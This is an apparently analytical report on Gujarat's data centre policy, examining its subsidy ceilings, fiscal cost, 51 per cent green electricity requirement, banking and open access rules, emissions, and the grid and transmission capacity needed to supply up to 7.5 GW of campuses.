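Support for running costs comes to Rs 35,500 crore, about eight times the Rs 4,480 crore for construction. Electricity duty is the most uncertain of the large items, but support for running costs would still make up 81 per cent of the total if it were excluded.

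A developer still has to finance almost the whole campus itself. Lenders may count future subsidies as income when they decide how much to lend, but the state pays most of the subsidies only if the computers are running. This keeps the state from paying large sums for empty buildings, but a developer whose tenants leave will lose much of its subsidy along with its rent.

The delay makes the subsidies worth much less than Rs 40,000 crore to an investor. If the state paid them in 20 equal yearly instalments after the campus opened, and the investor discounted future money at 10 per cent a year, they would be worth about Rs 17,000 crore on opening day. That is 21 per cent of the construction cost, compared with half before discounting.

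### The ceiling and the annual limit

The ceiling of 75 per cent is higher than under the general industrial policy, where EY puts total support at 10 to 50 per cent of eligible investment. For the 1 GW campus, the ceiling is Rs 45,000 crore, about Rs 5,000 crore more than the estimated subsidies. If the electricity price in the example rose by 3 per cent a year, the duty refunds would total Rs 22,000 crore instead of Rs 16,400 crore, and the project would reach the ceiling shortly before the end of the 20 years.

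Very large campuses would reach it much sooner because their eligible investment stops growing at Rs 60,000 crore.

| | 150 MW | 1 GW | 2 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed investment (Rs crore) | 12,000 | 80,000 | 160,000 |
| Most that can count as eligible (Rs crore) | 9,600 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Ceiling on aid (Rs crore) | 7,200 | 45,000 | 45,000 |
| Ceiling as a share of fixed investment | 60% | 56% | 28% |
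| Power subsidy and duty refunds over 20 years (Rs crore) | 5,200 | 34,600 | 69,200 |

The ceiling would reduce the 2 GW campus's electricity support by at least Rs 24,000 crore. Its developer would receive more support by applying for two separate 1 GW projects, if the High-Powered Committee allowed it. The limit on eligible investment applies to projects with more than Rs 75,000 crore of fixed investment, or about 940 MW at the assumed cost.

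The state will also spread the money over 20 years, paying no more than 5 per cent of the "total eligible incentive amount" in any year and carrying the rest forward. If this amount is the ceiling of Rs 45,000 crore, the 1 GW campus can receive up to Rs 2,250 crore a year. Its claims for running costs come to about Rs 1,780 crore a year, which leaves about Rs 470 crore for the construction subsidies. If the state paid nothing before the campus opened, the construction subsidies would take more than nine years to be paid in full.

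The phrase could instead mean the subsidies that a project actually earns. The annual limit would then be about Rs 2,000 crore, and the construction subsidies would take the full 20 years to pay out. The first reading is easier to administer, because nobody can know at the start how much electricity a campus will use over two decades.

The summaries also leave unclear when the 20 years of payments begin, a gap that could cost developers more. Electricity support starts when the campus opens. If the payment period starts at in-principle approval, a campus that takes four years to build will have only 16 years to collect 20 years of support. Unless the state pays late claims, the developer could lose the last four years, worth about Rs 7,100 crore.

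### The cost to the state

The state does not appear to have published an estimate of what the policy will cost. IANS listed the incentives when the state notified the policy but gave no spending figure. In September, the minister answered a question in the Assembly about the incentives, and Prokerala's account of his reply includes investment and capacity figures but no cost.

If developers build all 7.5 GW and use it as in the example, the power subsidy alone would cost about Rs 6,800 crore a year. That is about eight times what the state set aside for AI and digital governance in its 2026 budget, which was around Rs 850 crore according to the news site Indian Masterminds. It would take up just under 2 per cent of a state budget the size of the one for 2025-26, about Rs 3.7 lakh crore, on top of what Gujarat already spends on cheap electricity for farmers.

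The subsidy may not reach the full Rs 6,800 crore until the mid-2030s, because developers have eight years or more to invest after approval. The state's budget should be considerably larger by then, but the payments would continue into the 2050s, and a later government could not reduce them by approving fewer new projects.

The subsidies would total about Rs 3 lakh crore over 20 years if the state filled the 7.5 GW limit with campuses like the one in the example. Slightly more than half of this is tax that the data centres would pay and the state would refund. If a campus would not have come to Gujarat without the policy, refunding its electricity duty costs the state nothing, because there would have been no duty to collect. But the state would have to fund the power, capital and interest subsidies from other sources, at about Rs 20,000 crore per gigawatt. If the campus would have come anyway,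 the state also loses the taxes it refunds.

The summaries list no minimum number of jobs that a data centre must create to receive the subsidies. Under the general industrial policy, a project in a priority sector must invest at least Rs 10,000 crore and employ at least 3,000 people to qualify for the largest category of support, plus 500 more people for each further Rs 5,000 crore, according to JETRO's table. A factory costing as much as the 1 GW campus would have to employ 10,000 people to qualify. Few data centres could meet such a condition, as they need relatively few staff once construction ends.

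## What the 51 per cent green electricity rule requires

A data centre that wants Gujarat's subsidies must get at least 51 per cent of the electricity for its core operations from green and renewable sources. Deputy Chief Minister Harsh Sanghavi called the share mandatory at the launch, according to IANS's *Dholera aims to become world's largest data centre city* (2026). The rule's practical effect depends on definitions that are missing from the published summaries. If ordinary grid power counts as partly green, a campus in 2030 might have to buy only about 14 per cent of its electricity from dedicated green sources. If the state checks the share hour by hour, a campus that relies on solar power will need large batteries.

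### What counts as green

Dasgupta and colleagues describe the eligible supply as "green and renewable energy", and India Briefing as "renewable or green". Neither explains whether the two words mean different things. The state could borrow the definition that the Gujarat Electricity Regulatory Commission (GERC) uses in its *Terms and Conditions for Green Energy Open Access Regulations, 2024* (2024), which apply to large consumers who buy green power over the grid. The regulations define green energy as electricity from renewable sources, including hydropower and storage that runs on renewable power, plus any technology that the central government adds.

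The definition sets no size limit on hydropower, so electricity from large dams would count. It does not list nuclear power. That matters to data centres because a nuclear station, such as the one at Kakrapar in south Gujarat, can supply steady power day and night.

Whether the state accepts renewable energy certificates could make a bigger difference. Each certificate represents one megawatt-hour of renewable generation, and the generator can sell it separately from the electricity. If certificates count, a campus could run entirely on ordinary grid power and meet the 51 per cent requirement by buying them. The lawyers' summary says the electricity must be "sourced" from green energy, which suggests that campuses must buy the power itself, but a single word in a summary is weak evidence of what the policy requires.

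New 2026 rules from India's central electricity regulator provide for virtual power purchase agreements, according to Power Peak Digest's *Regulatory Updates*. In these agreements, a company typically guarantees a renewable plant's price and receives its certificates without taking any electricity. The rules also introduce multipliers, which give some plants more than one certificate per megawatt-hour. If Gujarat accepted certificates without correcting for the multipliers, a data centre could meet the 51 per cent requirement with less than 51 per cent renewable generation.

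### What "core operations" covers

Indian Infrastructure and India Briefing report that the 51 per cent rule applies to core operations. IANS refers to "operational electricity consumption", which sounds more like the whole site's use. Core operations clearly include the computers and should include cooling, since the computers would soon shut down without it, but none of the summaries specifies whether cooling counts.

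The 1 GW campus consumes 9.1 billion units a year, of which its computers use 7.0 billion. If the rule covers all consumption, the campus needs 4.6 billion green units. If it covers only the computers, the campus needs 3.6 billion, or 39 per cent of total consumption. The narrow reading would also reward inefficiency, because at a PUE of 1.5 instead of 1.3, the campus could comply with green power for only 34 per cent of its total consumption.

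### Measurement and penalties

None of the summaries gives the period over which the state will measure the share, the body that will check it or any penalty for falling short. An annual figure is the most likely choice, because companies usually report energy use by the year.

Officials could calculate an hourly green share as easily as an annual one for any site that buys its green power through open access. The policy requires meters that meet national and state grid standards, according to Dasgupta and colleagues, and GERC already accounts for open access power in 15-minute blocks.

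GERC's rules for captive plants, which are power plants that consumers own to supply themselves, suggest how enforcement might work. Owners must report their shareholdings and consumption by 31 October after each financial year. If they do not, the distribution company can ask GERC to withdraw their exemption from certain charges for that year and recover the money with a late payment surcharge.

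A similar penalty under the data centre policy would cost the 1 GW campus about Rs 1,730 crore in power subsidy and duty refunds for each year it missed the target, on the assumptions used earlier for electricity duty. Without a penalty, a developer would have little financial reason to keep buying green power when it costs more.

New campuses may also need time to reach 51 per cent, since a data centre and the solar farm supplying it rarely open at the same time. *Green data centres in India* (Shetty and Chandra, 2026) expects Indian states to move towards staged obligations and reporting based on contracts. It advises companies to specify in their agreements whether green power is a condition, a continuing duty or only a target, and who pays if it costs more than expected. Without such terms, a data centre operator could lose subsidies because its tenant refused to pay for green power.

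### Annual and hourly matching

A smaller site that draws a steady 100 MW uses 876 million units a year, and 51 per cent of that is about 447 million. Solar panels with a capacity of 204 MW would produce this much if their output averaged 25 per cent of capacity. The site would then comply if green electricity is counted over the whole year.

At midday the panels can produce 204 MW, twice what the site uses, and at night they produce nothing. On an average day they generate 1,224 megawatt-hours (MWh). If their output rises and falls smoothly over about nine and a half hours, the site can use only about 790 MWh of this as the panels produce it, or 33 per cent of the site's consumption. The owner must store, sell or "bank" the remaining 430 MWh or so.

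Banking means feeding surplus power into the grid and receiving a credit to use later. The distribution company supplies the surplus to other customers, then supplies the site from whatever plants are running when it uses its credit. The state would probably count those later units as green under an annual rule. It would not under an hourly rule, so the site would have to raise its green share from 33 to 51 per cent with batteries or with wind power at night.

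GERC changed its banking terms in August 2026. According to SolarQuarter's *GERC Revises Green Energy Open Access Banking Charges* (2026), the main terms are:

- The charge is Re 1 per unit from 1 September 2026 to 31 March 2027, and GERC will then set it every year between Rs 0.50 and Rs 1.50.
- A consumer can bank up to 30 per cent of its monthly consumption from the distribution company.
- Consumers cannot use power banked in off-peak hours during peak hours.
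- Credits expire at the end of the monthly billing cycle.

With average solar output, the 100 MW site could bank all its surplus. In a 30-day month, it would have a surplus of about 13 million units and draw about 48 million from the grid when its panels fell short. The banking limit, 30 per cent of that draw, would be 14.5 million units, slightly more than the surplus. In a month with 20 per cent more solar output, the surplus would rise to 19.5 million units and about 5 million would lapse. The site could not save the excess from a sunny May for a cloudy July, so it would need extra panels, some storage, or wind farms, which produce more in Gujarat during the monsoon.

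A developer also cannot assume that lapsed units count towards the 51 per cent. GERC's 2024 regulations entitle the renewable plant to certificates for them. If the plant sold those certificates and the data centre also claimed the units, two companies would be taking credit for the same green power.

The peak-hour restriction makes the early evening the hardest time to cover with green electricity. For Torrent Power's customers in Ahmedabad, Gandhinagar and Surat, the higher time-of-use charges apply from 6 to 8 am and from 5 to 11 pm, according to DeshGujarat's *GERC Unveils FY 2026-27 Power Tariff in Gujarat*. A site there could use midday solar credits after 11 pm but not at 8 pm. It could still meet an annual 51 per cent target by buying ordinary power in the evening and using its credits overnight.

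Banking the surplus at Re 1 per unit would cost the 100 MW site about Rs 16 crore a year, or 35 paise for each green unit it uses. The 1 GW campus draws about ten times as much electricity, so its annual cost would be around Rs 164 crore.

The data centres themselves could raise that charge. GERC (2026) calculated a cost of Rs 1.06 per unit from limited data supplied by the state-owned distribution companies, which had few green open access customers. The other companies sent no data or reported no such customers. A single 1 GW campus relying on solar would bank about 1.6 billion units a year. If distribution companies had to buy expensive night-time power to honour those credits, the charge could reach the Rs 1.50 ceiling.

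### Batteries

Unlike banking, a battery can carry midday solar power into the evening peak. The 1 GW campus would need about 4.5 gigawatt-hours of battery capacity to store its whole daily surplus, ignoring losses.

The policy offers little help with this cost. Even at Dholera, the 1 GW campus could receive at most Rs 150 crore for batteries, a tenth of its capital subsidy. Spread over 4.5 gigawatt-hours of storage, that is about Rs 330 (US$3.50) per kilowatt-hour, a very small fraction of the price of a grid battery. A developer will therefore choose batteries only if they are worthwhile with almost no subsidy.

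### Buying through open access

Under open access, a data centre signs a contract with a solar or wind farm and pays to have the power carried over the public grid. GERC's green open access rules allow this for consumers with a connection of at least 100 kW, so every data centre eligible for the policy easily qualifies. A long-term agreement lasts more than 12 years and up to 25, so it can cover the policy's 20 years of electricity subsidies.

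Two of the charges compensate the distribution company for losing a customer. Large consumers in India usually pay more than it costs to supply them, so that farmers and households can pay less, and the cross-subsidy surcharge replaces part of that contribution. The additional surcharge helps pay for power plants that the distribution company has already contracted. GERC cut it from Re 1 to Rs 0.76 per unit for April to September 2026, according to Mercom India's *Gujarat Cuts Additional Surcharge for Open Access Power to ₹0.76/kWh*.

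| Charge | Rate | Limits and exemptions |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission and wheeling | Set in GERC's orders | Consumer also bears losses on the wires |
| Cross-subsidy surcharge | Set in GERC's tariff orders | At most 20% of the average cost of supply; none on captive power |
| Additional surcharge | Rs 0.76 per unit, April to September 2026 | Falls to zero within four years; none on captive power |
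| Banking | Re 1 per unit, September 2026 to March 2027 | Only on banked power |
| Standby supply | Normal tariff plus 10% of the energy charge | No extra 10% with at least a day's notice |

If the 1 GW campus bought its 4.6 billion green units through open access and paid the additional surcharge of Rs 0.76 on each, the surcharge would cost it about Rs 350 crore in the first year. It can avoid the surcharge on power within its contract demand, the maximum load it pays the distribution company to keep available. Many data centres will want a large contract demand anyway, in case their solar or wind farms fail.

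A developer building a campus in phases cannot reserve grid access for the final phase at the outset and build the solar farm six years later. Policy approval gives a data centre at least eight years to invest, but a new renewable plant with long-term open access loses that access unless it starts operating within 24 months of the application, or by its scheduled date if that comes sooner.

GERC's banking terms may also not apply to a campus that takes power from the national transmission network. The policy offers feeders from either the state or the central transmission company. When a renewable plant connects to the interstate grid, central rules govern banking even if the consumer is on Gujarat's network. A site that relies on banking therefore has to consider where its supplier's plant is connected, as well as the supplier's price.

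### Captive plants

A data centre can avoid both surcharges by owning part of a power plant that supplies it. Under India's rules, a plant counts as captive if its users own at least 26 per cent of it and consume at least 51 per cent of its output. In a group captive arrangement, several companies share the plant. The 51 per cent captive threshold refers to the plant's output and is separate from the data centre policy's figure. A site could meet the captive rules while getting only a tenth of its electricity from the plant.

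Power Peak Digest's *Regulatory Digest April Edition* (2026) reports that the central government tightened the terms on 1 April 2026. Each user now has captive status only for the share of power proportionate to its equity, and pays both surcharges on anything beyond that. If two companies each held half of the users' equity and one took 70 per cent of the power, it would owe surcharges on the extra 20 per cent. Data centres that grow in phases would need to increase their shareholdings as their demand rises.

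### The utility's green tariff

The simplest option is to buy green power from the distribution company, because the data centre would not have to build or own a plant, or manage any banking. DeshGujarat reported that GERC set the extra charge for 2026-27 at 75 paise per unit, down from 90 paise.

The 1 GW campus would pay about Rs 350 crore extra a year to buy 51 per cent of its power this way. Spread over all its consumption, the premium is 38 paise per unit. The policy's subsidy is Re 1 per unit, so the developer could meet the rule and still keep 62 paise of the subsidy.

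This works only if the distribution company has enough green power to sell and the state accepts it. If the company assigned existing solar and wind power to the data centre, its other customers would receive a less green mix and total green generation would stay the same. A requirement to buy from new plants would prevent this, but no such condition appears in the summaries.

### A distribution licence of its own

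The policy also says the state may support a data centre's application for an electricity distribution licence, either directly or through an infrastructure co-developer. With a licence, a campus could buy power wholesale and distribute it over its own network. It should then avoid the surcharges that other distribution companies charge customers who leave, although it would still pay for transmission.

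GERC would also regulate a licensed campus as a distributor, and the campus would have to meet renewable purchase targets and supply sworn data for calculating banking charges. Taking on these obligations makes most sense for a large park with several tenants.

At Dholera the new licensee would operate alongside Torrent Power, which already distributes electricity there. GERC's *Tariff Order* (2026) sets Torrent Power's charges in the area. Indian law allows a second distributor in the same area if it uses its own wires.

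### How much the rule adds

India already requires many electricity buyers to use some green power. Its renewable consumption obligation binds distribution companies, open access consumers and captive users. Under the schedule that the central power ministry issued in 2023, the required share rises each year:

| Financial year | Required share |
|---|---|
| 2024-25 | 29.91% |
| 2025-26 | 33.01% |
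| 2026-27 | 35.95% |
| 2027-28 | 38.81% |
| 2028-29 | 41.36% |
| 2029-30 | 43.33% |

A data centre that buys all its power through open access or from captive plants has to meet this share itself. The policy adds 15 percentage points to that requirement in 2026-27 but fewer than 8 in 2029-30, when the addition would be about 0.7 billion units a year for the 1 GW campus. If the national share kept rising by two points a year, it would pass 51 per cent in 2033-34. Some campuses under the policy will not have opened by then, and their subsidies could run into the 2050s. The summaries include no increase in the 51 per cent requirement over that time.

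A data centre that buys all its electricity from the distribution company has no separate obligation, because the obligation falls on the company. If Gujarat's distribution companies meet the national target in 2029-30, their ordinary supply will be 43 per cent green. Renewables supplied about 32 per cent of the state's generation in 2024, according to a government-backed roadmap that Power Peak Digest cites.

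The policy's effect then depends on whether the state counts the green part of ordinary grid power towards the 51 per cent. If it does, the 1 GW campus needs dedicated green power for only about 14 per cent of its consumption in 2029-30, because the grid power it uses for the rest is 43 per cent green. The rule would then add 8 percentage points to the green share of ordinary supply. If the state does not count it, the campus buys 51 per cent from dedicated green sources and gets another 21 per cent from the green part of its grid power. The total would be 72 per cent, which is 29 points above ordinary supply.

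Even the larger figure might not add much green power across India. Under the central government's 2022 rules on green open access, if customers buy more green power than they are obliged to, their distribution company can count the excess towards its own target. The data centre's extra solar power could therefore allow the distribution company to buy less green power itself.

### Emissions from the other 49 per cent

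The Central Electricity Authority's official figure for average emissions from India's grid is a little over 0.7 kg of carbon dioxide per unit. The 1 GW campus could take up to 4.5 billion units a year from sources that are not green, which at that rate would cause about 3.1 million tonnes of emissions. If developers built all 7.5 GW and used it in the same way, the total would be about 23 million tonnes a year.

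The average probably understates the emissions of a campus that depends on solar, because such a campus takes most of its other power after sunset, when coal plants supply more of the grid. Indian coal power emits close to 1 kg of carbon dioxide per unit, so if coal supplied all of that other power, the 1 GW campus would cause nearly 4.5 million tonnes of emissions a year.

Banked power complicates the count further. Solar power that the campus sends to the grid at noon can displace coal power, offsetting the coal power the campus draws at night. But as Gujarat adds solar farms, the grid will more often have all the midday power it can use. An extra unit at noon will then displace very little coal, while a unit drawn at 10 pm will still come largely from coal.

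### Is 51 per cent high enough?

The best argument for a moderate threshold is that the last part of a round-the-clock green supply costs much more than the first. The 100 MW site needs 204 MW of panels to reach 51 per cent on an annual count. To run entirely on solar power, it would need at least 400 MW of panels and about 1,530 MWh of daily battery storage, even without allowing for cloudy weeks. That is roughly twice the panels, and three and a half times the storage it would need at 51 per cent to save its surplus for later use. Adding wind power would reduce the storage needed, but calm nights would still be a problem.

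Maharashtra's recent cut in its own requirement from 100 to 51 per cent supports the same conclusion. Shetty and Chandra see the cut as acknowledging the difficulties with continuous renewable supply, storage and open access. An impossible requirement would either deter developers or tempt officials to ignore it.

The price of firm green power weakens the case for stopping at 51 per cent. SolarQuarter's *GERC Approves INR 4.87/kWh Tariff For Torrent Power's 250 MW FDRE Procurement* (2026) reports that in August 2026 GERC approved a price of Rs 4.87 per unit for 250 MW of renewable power backed by storage, which the seller must be able to deliver on demand within the terms of its contract. This is below the Rs 6 assumed earlier for a data centre's electricity, although grid charges and losses would use up some or all of the difference. The contract is small beside a 1 GW campus. Still, a requirement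 of 60 or 70 per cent looks affordable for companies that receive Re 1 back on every unit.

Gujarat describes its target as "Hyperscale Green AI Data Centre capacity", IANS reported. "Green" is a generous label for campuses that may take almost half their electricity from fossil fuels, and the power subsidy makes it harder to defend. None of the summaries limits the subsidy to green units, so the 1 GW campus could collect about Rs 446 crore a year on the other 49 per cent. If the state spent the same total on green units alone, it could pay nearly Rs 2 per unit to a campus at the 51 per cent minimum, and developers would earn more by exceeding that minimum.

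Public reporting would at least let outsiders judge the green label. Policy Mandala's *Gujarat's Data Center Policy* points to the European Union, where data centres report their total energy use and the renewable share. Gujarat could publish the same figures, plus the renewable share for each hour, so that outsiders could tell a campus with wind farms and batteries from one that uses solar credits to cover coal power at night.

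## Where the electricity would come from

If developers build the full 7.5 GW and use it like the 1 GW campus in the earlier examples, the data centres will draw 7.8 GW on average and consume about 68 billion units a year. All of Gujarat consumed 146.5 billion units in 2024-25, according to DeshGujarat's *Gujarat tops in installed renewable energy capacity with 35.16 GW*. The state is adding solar farms quickly, so the yearly total may not be the main obstacle. But Gujarat already has too little power in the evening and too few lines to carry its solar power at midday, and the data centres could make both shortages worse.

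### Demand at full build-out

| | Data centres at 7.5 GW | Gujarat | Data centres relative to Gujarat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption in a year | 68.3 billion units | 146.5 billion units (2024-25) | 47% |
| Consumption in a day | 187 million units | 574 million units (16 October 2026) | 33% |
| Average draw, against the state's peak | 7.8 GW | 29.8 GW (16 October 2026) | 26% |
| Green electricity in a year | 34.8 billion units | 32.8 billion units (2024-25) | 106% |

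The last row is calculated from the 51 per cent rule. About 16 GW of solar panels, producing 25 per cent of their capacity on average, would supply the 34.8 billion units of green electricity. The grid also has to be able to carry the 9.75 GW that the sites would draw if every computer ran at full power at once.

Gujarat's other electricity consumption will also grow while developers build the data centres. If it grew by 5 per cent a year, it would reach about 239 billion units in 2034-35, and the data centres would then add 29 per cent to it instead of 47 per cent.

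Ghanshyam Prasad chairs the Central Electricity Authority (CEA), the central government's planning body for electricity. He expects data centres to remain a limited part of India's demand even if their capacity grows from less than 2 GW to between 24 and 26 GW, according to webindia123's *India's data-centre capacity may surge to 2426 GW* (2026). National figures support this view. At the usage assumed here, 25 GW would consume about 228 billion units a year. India generated 536 billion units in July to September 2026, according to Makhana Mornings' *India’s renewable power needs the right time and route to market* (2026), and at that rate the data centres would use about 11 per cent of the country's generation. The growth would affect Gujarat far more than the average state, because companies have proposed about 24 GW there, nearly as much as Prasad expects in all of India.

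### What the 74 GW consists of

When the government notified the policy, it argued that Gujarat's nearly 74 GW of installed power capacity makes the state well placed for data centres, IANS reported. CEA's *Installed Capacity (in MW) of the country as on 31.05.2026* (2026) gives a similar figure of 74.2 GW.

| Source | Gujarat's capacity, end of May 2026 (GW) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Solar, wind and other renewables | 48.4 | 65% |
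| Coal | 16.7 | 23% |
| Gas | 5.6 | 8% |
| Lignite | 1.4 | 2% |
| Nuclear | 1.0 | 1% |
| Large hydropower | 1.0 | 1% |

Installed capacity is the most that plants can produce in ideal conditions. Solar panels reach it for an hour or two on a clear day and produce nothing at night, while wind farms can produce almost nothing for days. Without the renewables in the first row, Gujarat has 25.8 GW, which is 4 GW less than its peak demand in October. Not all of that 25.8 GW is available at once, because some plants are always closed for repairs and gas plants are expensive to run when fuel prices rise, as they did in early 2026.

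The total also seems to include a lot of electricity that goes to other states. CEA divides the output of the central government's coal, gas and nuclear plants among the states entitled to it, but appears to count solar and wind farms in the state where they are located. Gujarat had an average of about 30 GW of renewable capacity during 2024-25. If those plants ran at an average of 25 per cent of capacity, they would have produced about 67 billion units, twice the 32.8 billion in the state's own figures. Buyers elsewhere in India probably took much of the difference.

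Solar output in October suggests the same. Gujarat reported about 12 GW during the day, although it already had 29.3 GW of solar capacity at the end of March, according to Wikipedia's *State-wise all India installed power generation capacity as of 31 March 2026*.

Gujarat's total installed capacity will keep rising, but that won't solve this problem. It grew by 1 GW in June, according to CEA's *Installed Capacity (in MW) of the country as on 30.06.2026* (2026). Renewables accounted for all of the growth, and the state's share of central coal plants fell by 154 MW.

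### The evening shortage

Gujarat's power demand reached a record 29,822 MW on 16 October 2026, 36.6 per cent more than a year earlier, according to IANS's *Gujarat records all-time high power demand of 29,822 MW* (2026). Farmers were irrigating their crops after a weak monsoon, the weather was hot, and factories were busy before the Diwali holiday. Low rainfall and light winds had also cut the output of dams and wind farms. Demand was hardest to meet from 5 to 11 pm, when solar output falls to zero and the state relies on coal and gas.

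The state arranged to buy 2,990 MW, a tenth of the record demand, on short-term contracts for October and asked people to use less electricity in the evening. It said supplies were adequate and expected demand to fall as the weather changed. The month was unusual, since demand across September and October rose by only about 12 per cent. But data centres would add 7.8 GW every evening regardless of the weather.

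Power exchanges, where utilities trade electricity at short notice, cannot reliably fill the gap. Several times in March and April 2026, buyers on the exchanges could not get 10 to 20 GW of the power they wanted, even at the legal maximum price, according to *Transmission gaps are beginning to constrain India’s rapid renewables integration* (2026) by the energy think tank Ember.

Gujarat has more plants on the way, but IANS's list shows that most of the capacity will arrive after 2030.

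| Planned supply | Size (MW) | Expected |
|---|---|---|
| Share of central hydropower plants | Over 1,200 | In phases from November 2026 to 2028-29 |
| Share of central thermal plants | Over 1,300 | In phases from 2027 to 2028-29 |
| New thermal plant at Ukai | 800 | September 2029 |
| Purchase under SHAKTI, a central coal allocation scheme | 4,000 | From 2030-31; tender still to come |
| Further share of central thermal plants | Over 5,000 | 2031-32; requested only |
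| Nuclear plant | 4,200 | First unit in 2032 |

Only about 3.3 GW of this should be available by September 2029. If developers built at the even pace described earlier, their data centres would draw about 2.5 GW by then, leaving 0.8 GW for growth in all other demand. The schedule fits a build-out lasting into the mid-2030s much better than one ending in 2029.

Some data centres could also help by using less power in the evening. A company can pause the training of an AI model for a few hours without harming the public, though its expensive chips would sit idle. The published summaries of the policy mention no reward for this, and the power subsidy slightly discourages it because the company loses Re 1 of subsidy for every unit it does not use.

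### Khavda and storage

The largest source of new green power in Gujarat is the renewable energy park at Khavda, in Kutch district near the border with Pakistan. Developers had commissioned 11.33 GW of its planned 37.35 GW by about the end of 2025, according to IANS's *Gujarat becomes India’s largest contributor to renewable energy capacity*. The data centres would need 16 GW of panels, which is more than everything built at Khavda by that date. In March 2025 the state still expected to have 37.35 GW of solar and wind projects in place by 2026, according to DeshGujarat's *Gujarat targets 37,350 MW renewable energy generation by 2026* (2025).

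Battery storage at Khavda is growing faster than planned generation. Adani Green Energy, India's largest renewable energy company, nearly doubled its battery capacity there from 3.55 gigawatt-hours (GWh) in June 2026 to 6.63 GWh in September, according to IANS's *Adani Green Energy expands battery storage capacity to 6.63 GWh* (2026). IANS's *Adani Green Energy surpasses 10 GWh battery storage at Khavda* (2026) reported 10.14 GWh by early December, almost half of India's grid battery capacity. A full charge would run 7.5 GW of data centres for about 1.3 hours.

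The state counted only 192 MW of batteries in operation in October, so its figure apparently leaves out Adani's. The state had contracts for another 5.5 GWh of storage, expected 1 GWh more by March 2027 and was seeking bids for 4 GWh.

The data centres would use about 47 GWh between 5 and 11 pm. Together, Adani's batteries and all those the state is planning would hold less than half of that, and other customers need them too.

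Pumped storage can cover longer gaps. These plants use spare electricity to pump water into a high reservoir, then release it through turbines when demand rises. Gujarat has few suitable plants so far. All the state's hydropower stations, including ordinary dams, total just under 2 GW, according to *Location wise Western region state-wise installed capacity as on 31/07/2026* (2026), a table from the central government's National Power Portal.

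Khavda's transmission lines could make it easier to connect more storage. They are sized for the midday solar peak, so they have spare capacity at night, and a recent rule change lets batteries use it without a new grid connection. Ember estimates this spare capacity at about 35 GW. That is three times the generating capacity commissioned at Khavda by the end of 2025, so the estimate probably includes connections for plants not yet built.

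Ember estimates that stored solar power costs Rs 7 to 8 per unit, including transmission. This is less than the Rs 9 to 10 that many states pay at the evening peak, but more than the Rs 6 assumed earlier for a data centre's electricity.

### Wasted solar power

India also wastes green electricity in the middle of the day. Grid operators order solar and wind farms to reduce their output, which is called curtailment, when transmission lines are full or coal plants cannot cut theirs quickly enough. Lines in western India fill up quickly because Gujarat and Rajasthan have nearly half of the country's solar capacity, according to AsiaOne's *India's power demand is surging* (2026).

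Estimates of curtailment in 2026 differ widely. *India's grid capacity puzzle* (2026) gives 6.8 billion units for the first half of the year, or 4.9 per cent of renewable generation. Ember estimates only 0.47 billion units for the first quarter and attributes 0.3 billion of that to a lack of transmission lines. Its estimate includes only plants on the interstate grid, and it describes its method as conservative. If both figures covered the same plants, curtailment would have risen more than tenfold in the second quarter, so most of the gap probably comes from differences in what each source counts.

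Makhana Mornings reported that the research firm JMK put September's curtailment at 0.38 billion units, 43 per cent less than in August. But JMK counted days with no published data as having no curtailment.

Some curtailment is normal, because a grid that could carry every unit on the sunniest day would have many lines that were barely used for the rest of the year. Ashwin Gambhir, an energy analyst, told The Core that emergency orders to cut output affected only 3.7 per cent of India's solar and wind generation in the second half of 2025.

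New plants lose much more of their output than average. In May 2026 a third of India's 54.8 GW of recently commissioned renewable capacity depended on temporary grid access, and these plants lost 50 to 60 per cent of their output during solar hours, according to Business Today's *Does grid curtailment challenge India’s renewable energy growth?*. The problem was worst in Rajasthan and Gujarat. Some projects lost 80 to 90 per cent, according to Binit Das's *Renewable developers seek Rs 3,000 crore as grid delays mount*. A data centre that buys from such a solar farm could miss the 51 per cent requirement even if its panels work.

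Data centres could use some of the surplus, since they need power at midday too. If solar power can reach the rest of Gujarat but cannot leave the state, a new campus almost anywhere in Gujarat could use it. But if the power cannot leave Khavda, a campus at Dholera, about 300 km away, would have to wait for new transmission lines. The 16 GW of solar panels needed to meet the 51 per cent rule would also produce up to 8 GW more at midday than the data centres use, adding to the surplus unless developers included wind farms and batteries.

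### Connecting a 1 GW campus

A 1 GW campus draws 1.3 GW when all its computers run at full power. The voltage of its connection determines how much current the lines must carry:

current = power ÷ (√3 × voltage)

The campus would need about 11,400 amperes at 66 kilovolts (kV) but about 1,900 at 400 kV. The lower current would cause far smaller losses in the line, so a campus of this size would usually connect at 400 kV or more and have its own substation, where transformers lower the voltage in stages.

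The policy promises help with two "independent and electrically diverse feeders" from the state or central transmission network, according to a legal summary by Dasgupta and colleagues. Each feeder must be able to carry the whole 1.3 GW so that the campus keeps its full supply if the other fails. The two should also come from different substations, so that one fault cannot cut both. One campus would therefore need 2.6 GW of line capacity, and the full 7.5 GW would need about 19.5 GW. The summary does not say who pays for the second feeder.

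Two feeders protect a campus against the loss of one line, but not against disturbances across the grid. India had 68 major disturbances at renewable energy complexes between January 2022 and June 2025, according to Puja Das's *India sees 68 major renewable sector grid disturbances*. The largest reduced generation by up to 7 GW. Most of the incidents in Rajasthan and Gujarat involved plants that broke rules requiring them to stay connected when the voltage suddenly drops or rises. Data centres can cause the opposite problem, a sudden surplus of power, if several large campuses leave the grid together because their equipment switches to batteries when the voltage dips.

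Those batteries run the computers for a few minutes while diesel generators start. The campus would need more than 430 generators of 3 MW each, plus spares. At the campus's average load, they would burn about 260,000 litres of diesel an hour, assuming a quarter of a litre per kilowatt-hour. Diesel can get a campus through an outage of several hours, but not through a two-year delay to a transmission line.

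### Building times

| Project | Typical time in India |
|---|---|
| Solar or wind farm | 12 to 18 months |
| Data centre building | 18 to 24 months |
| Transmission line and substation | 24 to 36 months or longer |
| Coal plant | 36 to 60 months |

A developer that orders its grid connection and its first building on the same day can therefore expect to finish the building first. Transmission lines are also often late. Binit Das reports that only about 12 per cent of the competitively bid transmission projects completed by March 2026 met their deadline. Ember found that western India does better than other regions, but only 22 per cent of its major interstate projects due in 2026-27 were on schedule, and 20 per cent were at least a year late. Land disputes are the most common cause of delay, followed by slow forest and environmental clearances.

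The central government told Parliament in July that AI data centres would add 26.3 GW of load by 2031-32, and that it planned to expand the transmission network at a cost of Rs 9.16 lakh crore, according to ANI's *AI Data Centres to Boost Power Demand by 26.3 GW* (2026). But engineers cannot design the last stretch of a line until they know where the campus will be, so that work must wait for the High-Powered Committee to choose its projects. Dholera and Jamnagar are more than 200 km apart, and the policy's summaries name no new line or substation for either.

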